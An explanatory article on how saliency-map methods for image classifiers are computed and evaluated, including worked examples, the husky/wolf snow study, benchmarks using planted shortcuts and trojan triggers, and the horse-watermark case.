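# Saliency maps as explanations of image models: what they show and whether they correspond to concepts people understand

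## How saliency maps are computed and what each kind measures

A saliency map is an image-shaped array of scores for how much each pixel or region mattered to one output of a model. Software usually overlays the scores on the original picture as colour, so the map for a photograph that a neural network labelled "bird" might show the beak in red. Saliency maps have become one of the main tools for explaining image models, and people tend to conclude from a map like this that the network found the beak and therefore answered "bird". That conclusion assumes that the output really depends on the red pixels, and that the network detected a beak there, as a person would, rather than an orange patch or a sharp corner in the same place. Whether either assumption holds depends a good deal on how the map was computed, because different procedures can produce similar-looking maps while measuring quite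 different things.

The term has an older meaning in the study of vision, where a saliency map predicts which parts of a scene will draw people's eyes. Researchers can check these predictions against eye-tracking recordings. The maps discussed here describe what a network's output depended on, and researchers have no comparable recordings to check them against.

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture as a list of numbers, $x$, and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The list has three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 150,528 numbers. The classifier computes the logits through layers of simple arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training on labelled pictures. The logit of class $c$ is written $S_c(x)$. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit, and a last step, the softmax,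 converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. An attribution method assigns each input feature, here each pixel or region, a share of importance for one output. That output is usually the logit, since the probability of "bird" can go up merely because the logit of "aeroplane" went down.

### Five ways to draw a map

The gradient map rests on a piece of school calculus. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a classifier simple enough to need no explaining, a linear one, in which the logit is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear. Close to any one picture $x_0$, though, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the logit:

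$$S_c(x) \approx w^{T}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

To draw the map, one runs the picture forward through the network, then makes a single backward pass, as in training, to get the derivative of the logit with respect to every input number. Each pixel's brightness is the largest absolute value among the derivatives for its three colours. At a bright pixel, a tiny change would move the logit a lot, but the map doesn't show whether increasing the pixel's values would raise or lower it, because the absolute value removes the sign. Gradient maps tend to look speckled. To reduce this, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) proposes averaging the maps of some 50 copies of the picture, each with random noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range added.

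Occlusion needs no calculus at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded, at every position, the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The importance of a region $R$ is then a plain difference between two runs of the network:

$$\text{importance of } R = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } R \text{ in grey})$$

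One occlusion experiment covered parts of each picture with a grey square and measured the change in the class's probability rather than its logit. In a picture of a Pomeranian and a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" when the ball was left in view. This is direct evidence that the face mattered. Bau (2024), in the course notes *Salience Maps*, points out that the method takes hundreds of runs for one picture, and that the choice of a grey square rather than a circle or a blur is arbitrary.

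Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, requires a baseline: a reference input $x'$, often an all-black image, that stands for "nothing there". The method fades the picture in from the baseline along a straight line, takes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average for each pixel by the distance that pixel has travelled:

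$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. The attraction of the formula is a property called completeness: the scores of all the pixels add up exactly to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, the difference between the logit for the picture and the logit for the baseline. This is the fundamental theorem of calculus at work. At each point of the fade the logit changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all pixels, of derivative times distance, and adding up the rates from start to finish gives the total change. The baseline has an awkward side effect. A black pixel has travelled no distance from a black baseline, so its score is zero whatever the network does with it. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same effect in maps that multiply a gradient by the pixel's value: a network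 that correctly recognises a black ball on a white ground will never get a map with the ball highlighted. (Layer-wise relevance propagation also divides up an output score, but hands it back from layer to layer by fixed rules, without a path of faded pictures.)

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff fairly among the players. Here the players are pixels. Let $v(S)$ be the logit when the pixels in the set $S$ keep their real values and all others take the baseline's. Now start from the baseline and reveal the $d$ pixels one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of pixel $i$ is the average jump in the logit at the moment when pixel $i$ appears:

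$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\Big]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of pixels that come before $i$. These scores, too, add up to the full difference between picture and baseline. The trouble is the number of sets, $2^d$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the limit for exact calculation at around 20 features, and even a small picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000. Programs therefore sample a limited number of orders, or merge the pixels into a few dozen patches first. LIME, a related method, also scores partly masked copies of the picture and then fits a simple linear model to the results.

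Grad-CAM works part of the way inside the network. In a convolutional network each layer holds a stack of small grids called feature maps, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position in the picture. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues took the last such layer, on the grounds that its patterns are the most meaningful ones that still have a position. Their procedure computes the derivative of the logit with respect to every cell of every grid $A^k$, averages the derivatives over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get one weight per grid, adds up the grids with those weights, and sets whatever comes out negative to zero:

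$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM includes the last step to keep only evidence in favour of the class. In the networks used in the paper, the grids measure 14 by 14 cells, so the map is blurry when enlarged to the size of the picture. Multiplying it by a map from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals on the way back, restores fine detail. Grad-CAM is popular and takes little computation, but its scores don't have to satisfy an equation, as those of integrated gradients do. Bau remarks that the averaging step has no simple theoretical justification beyond working well in practice.

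### Two pixels, worked by hand

A picture with two pixels is enough to make these methods disagree. Take the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) drew as a tiny network in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. The score climbs from 0 to 1 as the sum of the two pixels goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. One lit pixel is as good as two. Let the picture be $(1, 1)$, both pixels lit, and the baseline $(0, 0)$.

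At $(1, 1)$ the sum is 2, well inside the flat part of $f$, so the gradient is zero for both pixels and the gradient map is blank. Occluding one pixel at a time doesn't change the score either, because $f(0, 1)$ and $f(1, 0)$ are both 1, the same as $f(1, 1)$. Yet deleting both pixels takes the score from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients follow the line $(\alpha, \alpha)$ from the baseline to the picture, along which the function is $1 - \max(0, 1 - 2\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to each pixel is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half and 0 afterwards, so its integral is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. Each pixel's value changes by 1, so each pixel receives $\tfrac{1}{2}$. Shapley values average each pixel's contribution over the two orders in which the pixels can be added. In either order, the first pixel raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each pixel's average is also $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

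Two procedures therefore give both pixels zero and two give both a half, and all four calculations are correct. The zeros result from saturation, which can easily occur in photographs because many objects have repeated parts, such as an animal's eyes or a car's wheels. If either eye alone were enough for a network to answer "cat", covering one eye at a time with a grey square would suggest that neither matters, while covering both with a larger square would show that they matter a great deal.

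The halves are sensible as shares of the credit, but they are not necessarily the better answer. Sarpong and Commey use a second function, $x_1 x_2$, as their running example, in which the score is 1 only if both pixels are lit.

| Calculation at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0) | Either pixel is enough: $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ | Both pixels are necessary: $x_1 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
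| Fall in score when one pixel goes to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in score when both go to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values produce the same map for "either will do" and "both or nothing", even though the first rule requires only one of the two pixels and the second requires both. The effect of darkening a single pixel appears only in the rows where the gradient map and occlusion seemed to fail.

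The even split also depends on the baseline. When Sarpong and Commey move the baseline for $x_1 x_2$ from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, integrated gradients assign the whole score to pixel 2, because only pixel 2 differs from the new baseline. Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at the point $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients assign the whole score to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

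The original argument for integrated gradients relies on axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution method should have. One axiom requires that if the picture and baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The gradient map breaks this rule wherever the function has gone flat. Another axiom requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same map. These axioms rule out some methods, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims that only integrated gradients satisfies the axioms. They prove four new versions, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method within a stated class that satisfies a given set of axioms. A user still has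 to choose the class and the baseline.

### Four questions that one picture can seem to answer

The two-pixel example shows that saliency maps can measure different quantities, which a coloured picture does not distinguish. A gradient map measures sensitivity, or how the logit would change if a pixel changed very slightly, so zero is the right answer where the logit is flat. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the difference between the picture's logit and a baseline's logit among the pixels. Grad-CAM fits neither description neatly, since it combines a sensitivity (the averaged gradient) with a measure of how strongly each pattern is present.

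A causal explanation requires knowing what would happen under an intervention, a deliberate change to one thing with the rest held fixed. Of the five procedures, only occlusion computes each score from a single such change. Shapley values also involve switching pixels off, but they average over so many combinations that a score doesn't show the effect of any particular change, as the table shows. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing attribution with causal effect a major source of misreading where the stakes are high.

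Even occlusion results need careful interpretation, because a grey square hides part of the image but also adds four sharp edges and a patch of colour that may never have appeared in such a place in the training images. This makes the picture an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those the model was trained on, and the model's behaviour on it may be arbitrary. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same objection to tests that alter the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the logit falls, since it might fall only because the network was never trained on such pictures.

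None of the five procedures shows which concept the network used, where a concept is a property that people in a field name and reason with, such as stripes or a lung nodule. The procedures score positions, and a position in a photograph always has several properties at once. The square that hid the Pomeranian's face hid its eyes, fur, colour and outline together, so the drop in probability shows that something there mattered, but not which property. Sharper maps narrow the possibilities. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that the blob over a cat does not reveal why the network answered "tiger cat" in particular, and that their high-resolution version highlights the stripes, pointed ears and eyes. But the pixels on a stripe are also a certain orange and lie next to a strong edge, and a network could be relying on any of these properties.

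Looking for a concept inside the network does not help much, because a network can represent something people have a name for and still base its answer on something else. Zeiler and Fergus found that, for a picture of a car, the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

A different ambiguity lies in the word "why". Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and both from the broader "Why dog?". Fur texture may be just what separates a husky from a shih-tzu and yet have no bearing on why the picture shows a dog and not a cat. The usual map is for one class taken alone. For the gradient map the comparative version is easy to write down: since the network prefers class $A$ to class $B$ exactly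 when $S_A(x) - S_B(x)$ is positive, one differentiates the difference,

$$\frac{\partial (S_A - S_B)}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial S_A}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial S_B}{\partial x}$$

and a pixel that raises both logits equally drops out. Such a pixel can be among the brightest in the ordinary map for "husky" while contributing nothing to the choice of husky over shih-tzu.

A Grad-CAM map for one class can look right even when the network predicts another. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the two animals almost none. The maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the correct animals. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness, which is fair if the aim is to find the animals.

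### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that it agrees with what a person expects the model to use. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for models that process language in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They noted that an explanation can have one property without the other, and criticized many papers for blurring the two.

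Suppose a network distinguishes photographs of gulls from photographs of crows using only the strip of sky along the top edge. Its answer changes if the sky is replaced, but not if the bird is. A saliency map that highlights a gull's beak and wings is plausible, because people would expect the network to use those features, but unfaithful, because the network ignores them. A map that highlights only the strip of sky is faithful, but most people would take it for a malfunction and choose the first map as the better explanation, even though it hides the network's reliance on the sky.

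This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of any test of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by looking whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the map. Jacovi and Goldberg extend the point to tests of usefulness by imagining a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with its help, because sensible-looking highlights would mean a correct answer, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

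Much of the early evidence for saliency maps concerned plausibility in this sense. Simonyan and colleagues entered theirs in a contest for drawing boxes around objects and got an error rate of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 for the winner, with a network that had not been trained on boxes. That is an impressive result for finding objects, but the contest scored maps by how well they agreed with boxes that people drew, so the faithful map of the gull network would have failed.

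Selvaraju and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness separately, using occlusion as the reference. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's ranking of regions had a correlation of 0.254 with the ranking by occlusion, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is the more faithful of the two, and by this measure it is. But its correlation is still low, and the Grad-CAM and occlusion rankings disagree about many regions.

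In an example from Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network labels a photograph of a dog with a book as "greyhound". The gradient map and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some of the area around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. The chapter calls the Grad-CAM result senseless, but notes that there is nothing to check any of the maps against. The judgment is therefore based only on plausibility. The Grad-CAM map may be wrong, or the network may really have used the book to choose its label.

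Faithfulness has to be estimated indirectly, and the estimates rest on assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanations of text models, describes this as still an open problem, in which different stand-in measures can lead to different conclusions for different tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against hoping for a method that is always faithful, since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Answering that requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what a model relies on. The surest way to get it is to train a network to rely on a feature the experimenter chose, using pictures in which that feature goes together with the label.

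## A wolf classifier that relied on snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier. They hand-picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then fitted a simple classifier to the output of an early layer of Inception, an image network from Google. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Snow was a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the world. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to know whether people would notice this, first unaided and then with maps from LIME, the method their paper introduced.

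### How LIME draws a map

LIME needs no access to the inside of the classifier, only the ability to submit pictures and read off the probabilities. A standard image-processing program first cuts the picture $x$ into contiguous patches of similar pixels. LIME then makes many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of patches in plain grey, and runs the classifier on every copy. For each copy $z$ it records the probability $f(z)$ of the class in question, say "wolf", along with a list $z'$ that has a 1 for every patch left visible and a 0 for every grey one. Finally it looks for one weight per patch such that the weights of the visible patches add up, as nearly as possible, to the classifier's output:

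$$\min_w \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\Big(f(z) - \sum_j w_j z'_j\Big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $D$ is the distance between a copy and the original picture. The factor $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly that weight falls with distance. To keep the map readable, LIME limits how many patches can have a nonzero weight; the limit is ten in one of the paper's examples. The map shows the patches with positive weights and leaves the rest grey. In 2016, computing one map for Inception took about ten minutes.

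Suppose a picture has just two patches, the animal and the snow. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.8 for the whole picture, 0.7 with the animal in grey, 0.1 with the snow in grey, and 0 with both in grey. Weights of 0.7 for the snow and 0.1 for the animal reproduce all four numbers, and the map highlights mainly the snow. But if either patch alone were enough for a probability of 1, no pair of weights would fit all four numbers, and the best-fitting weights would depend on $\sigma$. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful explanation of this kind, and suggest reporting how well the weights fit. They also point out that patches cannot explain a model that calls every sepia-toned picture "retro", because the sepia covers the whole picture.

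### Twenty-seven students

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The two mistakes were on a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the responses and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

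| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues had built in the reliance on snow, so the students who changed their minds were right to do so, and the study is good evidence that a map can expose a flaw tied to a specific part of the picture. It is harder to tell how much of the change came from the maps, because every student saw the same ten photographs a second time and no comparison group did so without maps. Later experiments partly fill this gap. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reran the husky and wolf task and measured how well people could predict the biased classifier's answers. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad all improved their predictions significantly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that describes these experiments,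 adds that uninformative maps made people's predictions worse than no maps, so the benefit did not come just from having more to look at.

The students may not have identified the right concept. The classifier also predicted "wolf" for light backgrounds without snow, so it may have been using brightness. A grey patch can't show which one mattered, because it removes snow and brightness together. A student who concluded that the classifier detects snow might not have expected it to mistake a husky on pale sand for a wolf.

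The same paper includes a map from a model with no deliberately planted flaw. Inception had mislabelled an acoustic guitar as "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues write that such an explanation increases trust because it shows that the network was not behaving unreasonably, but that is only a judgement of plausibility.

The husky study was also an easy test. Students could suspect the background from the two mistakes alone, and 12 had guessed the flaw before seeing any map. An engineer who inherits a model may have no such clue. The snow also occupied a particular part of the image. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which need not show up in any one spot. No student saw maps of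 a sound classifier, so the study could not test whether maps also cause false alarms.

### Shortcuts the user does not know about

Adebayo and colleagues tested this on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a marker to the training pictures of one class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blur over the background. For example, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To check whether a model relied on the marker, they added it to pictures that had no marker and that the model assigned to other classes, and counted how many switched to the marked class. They classed a model as flawed if more than 85 per cent switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did.

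To compare maps they used a score of visual similarity on which two random images come out close to 0. They read 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. Some of their results for the text tag:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands: flawed model's map of a tagged picture, against the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
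| Hands: normal model's map of a tagged picture, against the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs: flawed model's map of a tagged picture, against the tag alone | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs: normal model's map of a tagged picture, against the tag alone | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Hands: flawed against normal model, untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the tag was in the picture, the flawed models' maps highlighted it, but so did the maps of normal models. For dogs, the gradient map resembled the tag slightly more when the model's answer didn't depend on the tag (0.76) than when it did (0.71). A normal model's map may still correctly show sensitivity, since the tag's pixels can affect a logit without changing the answer, but a person who takes the map as evidence of a shortcut will be wrong. For the blurred background, every method performed poorly on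 every measure, even when the user knew what to look for.

The last row covers an engineer who has only untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case, which slightly overstates their results. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the flawed models' maps did differ from the normal models' maps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the conclusion. It proposes a different way to score explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some explanations may reveal the shortcut. In practice, though, an engineer has only one model and no normal version to compare it with.

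People did not do much better than the scores suggest. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants got a warning about possible shortcuts. Without any explanation, the median rating for the flawed model was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, with or without the warning, so the maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The rating fell to 2 only among warned participants who used TCAV, a method that measures how far a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance, which means the user must already have thought of the shortcut.

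### Rules that combine several regions

The models so far each had one shortcut to find. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) examines models whose answers can depend on a combination of objects. The pictures are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels containing up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Under a simple rule, the label is 1 whenever the large box is present. A more complex rule requires both boxes. In others, the label depends on one object if the small box is present and on another if it is absent, such as the large box in the first case and the letter in the second. Kim and colleagues trained a network on each of seven rules and confirmed that it had learned the rule by checking that it correctly labeled new pictures of every combination of objects.

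A map passed if more than half of its total importance fell on the objects that mattered. Under the two simple rules, most methods passed on average, but the gradient map and SmoothGrad did not. Under the five complex rules, every method's average fell, and only a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation passed for every combination of objects under at least one rule. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule, so a user could not have worked out from its maps which rule the network followed. Even under the simple rules, methods assigned importance to irrelevant objects simply because they were in the picture. When photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background, each method's worst scores were far below the pass mark, even for the simple rules.

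Part of the trouble is that a saliency map can't mark an absent object, which has no pixels to colour. Under the conditional rule, a picture with a small box but no large one is labelled 0 because the small box is present and the large box is absent. Kim and colleagues' answer key can include only the small box, so even a map that matched the key perfectly would omit half of the reason.

### Sixteen methods and a sticker

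Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the maps on an easier task in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*. They planted trojans, which are hidden behaviours that make a network give a chosen answer whenever a chosen trigger appears. One trojan was meant to make the network answer "bullfrog" when a smiley-face sticker appeared anywhere in the picture. Each of the four stickers used to test the maps fooled the network on at least 85 per cent of the pictures it was meant to work on. The researchers then tested whether 16 attribution methods, including LIME, highlighted the sticker in pictures that contained one.

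The score was the total pixel-by-pixel difference between the map and a perfect one with 1 on the sticker and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, which draws outlines without using the network. But most of them almost never beat a blank map, and only occlusion did so often.

Casper and colleagues caution that a map can score worse than a blank one and still be informative, because a person can notice the sticker without the map colouring all of it and nothing else. They also note that a blank map is a weak baseline, since colouring a single pixel under the sticker and nothing else would beat it. The score can be harsh. The picture has 50,176 pixels and the sticker covers 4,096 of them, so a blank map has an error of 4,096. A map that coloured the sticker perfectly but put a faint 0.1 on every other pixel would have an error of 4,608 and score worse than the blank map,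 although anyone looking at it would see the sticker at once.

A later version of the paper replaces this score with a correlation, which doesn't penalise an even haze, and adds a second network. Occlusion was again the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. LIME, the gradient map and sampled Shapley values beat it on average, by modest margins. Occlusion therefore leads even without the harsh score, though the task may have helped, since a compact sticker is close to ideal for a method that slides a square across the picture. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with small features, large features and sets of features.

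*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) refines the approach. One of its measures is the share of the trigger's pixels that appear among the map's highest-scoring pixels, which depends only on how the map ranks pixels. Another replaces those high-scoring pixels with the same pixels from the original picture, before the trigger was added. If the map has marked the trigger correctly, the network should return to its normal answer, and the test doesn't need a grey square to cover the pixels. The paper's comparison of nine methods leaves out LIME and occlusion as unreliable and computationally demanding, so it cannot confirm or overturn occlusion's lead.

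### Looking for a flaw without a suspect

All of these localisation tests use pictures that contain the trigger. Evidence about pictures without it is mixed. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to call a picture "automobile" if it had a white square in one corner. When the square was present, the brightest point fell on it in 96 per cent of pixel-level maps and in all Grad-CAM maps. When the square was absent, the brightest point still fell on the empty corner in 56 per cent of pixel-level maps and 92 per cent of Grad-CAM maps. An engineer who saw an empty corner highlighted in many pictures might well become suspicious.

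*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a less successful result with a network that recognised sheep by a red patch. When the network mistook a sheep without a patch for a cow, the Grad-CAM map didn't show why. Finding the training pictures that had most influenced the answer, then mapping the pixels that mattered in them, did reveal the reason. The corner square may have been an easier case because it always appeared in the same place, and a network can learn to check one place.

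A map that highlights the right object does not prove that a model is free of shortcuts either. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted three kinds of shortcut: a coloured patch, a matching background, and a colour cast over the whole picture. During training, they penalised networks whose maps highlighted areas outside the garment. This raised the maps' agreement with the garment's outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer matched the label rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with the background removed worked better, with gains of up to 4.8 points, but it was less effective against the colour cast, which also tints the garment.

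Some recent methods don't rely on people inspecting saliency maps one at a time. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up importance over labelled regions such as "rock" or "water" across many photographs. This can show that a model recognises climbing by the rock wall, without a special test set of climbers away from rock walls. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of different models. According to *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), pooling maps over a dataset has a weakness, because it assumes that the shortcut acts in the same place in every picture.

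Another option is to cluster the maps, in the hope that pictures the model classifies by a shortcut will group together. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, found that this works poorly when the features are complex or when very few pictures break the link between shortcut and label. Medical datasets are often small and contain few such pictures.

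## A horse classifier that relied on a photographer's watermark

In 2015 a group in Berlin found a shortcut that nobody had planted, unlike the snow behind the wolves and the tags and stickers in the later tests. A saliency map for a photograph of a horse had its highest scores in the bottom left corner, on a small copyright tag. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first reported the case, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) made it a prominent success story for saliency maps. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. He had actually learned to read the faces of the people asking the questions, and he couldn't answer when he couldn't see them (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

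Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the success story in *Feature salience*. They trained some classifiers that could use a watermark as a shortcut and others that could not, and saliency maps highlighted the watermark for both.

### How layer-wise relevance propagation divides a score

The maps in the horse study came from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which the same Berlin group had developed. LRP starts with the score for a class and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. At each step it divides a neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If input $i$ has the value $x_i$ and its connection to neuron $j$ has the weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$. The most common version, the epsilon rule, is

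$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a positive number that prevents division by zero.

An example network has two inputs, one for the tag and one for the horse, and two neurons between them and the output. The tag contributes 3 to the first neuron and the horse contributes 1, so its value is 4. Only the horse contributes to the second neuron, whose value is 2. The output is twice the first neuron plus the second, or 8 + 2 = 10. With $\epsilon$ at zero, the backward pass gives the first neuron a relevance of 8 and the second a relevance of 2. It splits the 8 three to one, with 6 going to the tag and 2 to the horse, and the horse also gets the 2 from the second neuron. The final scores are 6 for the tag and 4 for the horse, which add up to the output.

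With $\epsilon = 1$, the same steps give 4.4 and 2.7, so about 3 of the 10 units disappear, but the scores become more stable. If two contributions almost cancel, say 10 and −9.9, then dividing by their sum of 0.1 turns a relevance of 1 into scores of 100 and −99. A larger $\epsilon$ makes such scores smaller. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, while Bach and colleagues chose 100 for the horse classifier because it did best in a test that altered the highest-scoring regions first and measured how fast the prediction fell.

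Another version, the alpha-beta rule, divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. Under either rule, an input of zero contributes nothing, so it gets no relevance, whatever its weights. This matters when Clark and colleagues change how their pictures store colours.

### The tag in the corner

The benchmark was PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on it. One was a neural network that had first learned from ImageNet, a far larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of small patches of edges, both for the whole picture and for areas such as its bottom third, and feeds them to a linear classifier. On horses the two were almost equally good, with an average precision of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5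 for the Fisher vector classifier. (The measure is 100 per cent when every horse picture ranks above every other picture.)

The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the corner with the tag. The researchers then searched the dataset and found similar tags on about one in five horse pictures, which nobody had noticed in almost a decade of use.

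When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed to "horse".

The map usefully drew attention to the tag, which no one had thought of before. But it was coarse, because the method spread each patch's relevance evenly over the patch's pixels, and a high score in a corner does not show what would happen if the corner changed. The edits showed that the tag was necessary for the answer "horse" in the horse picture, and that adding it to the car picture was enough to produce that answer. These edits were interventions, so they would be just as convincing if the researchers had found the tag by chance.

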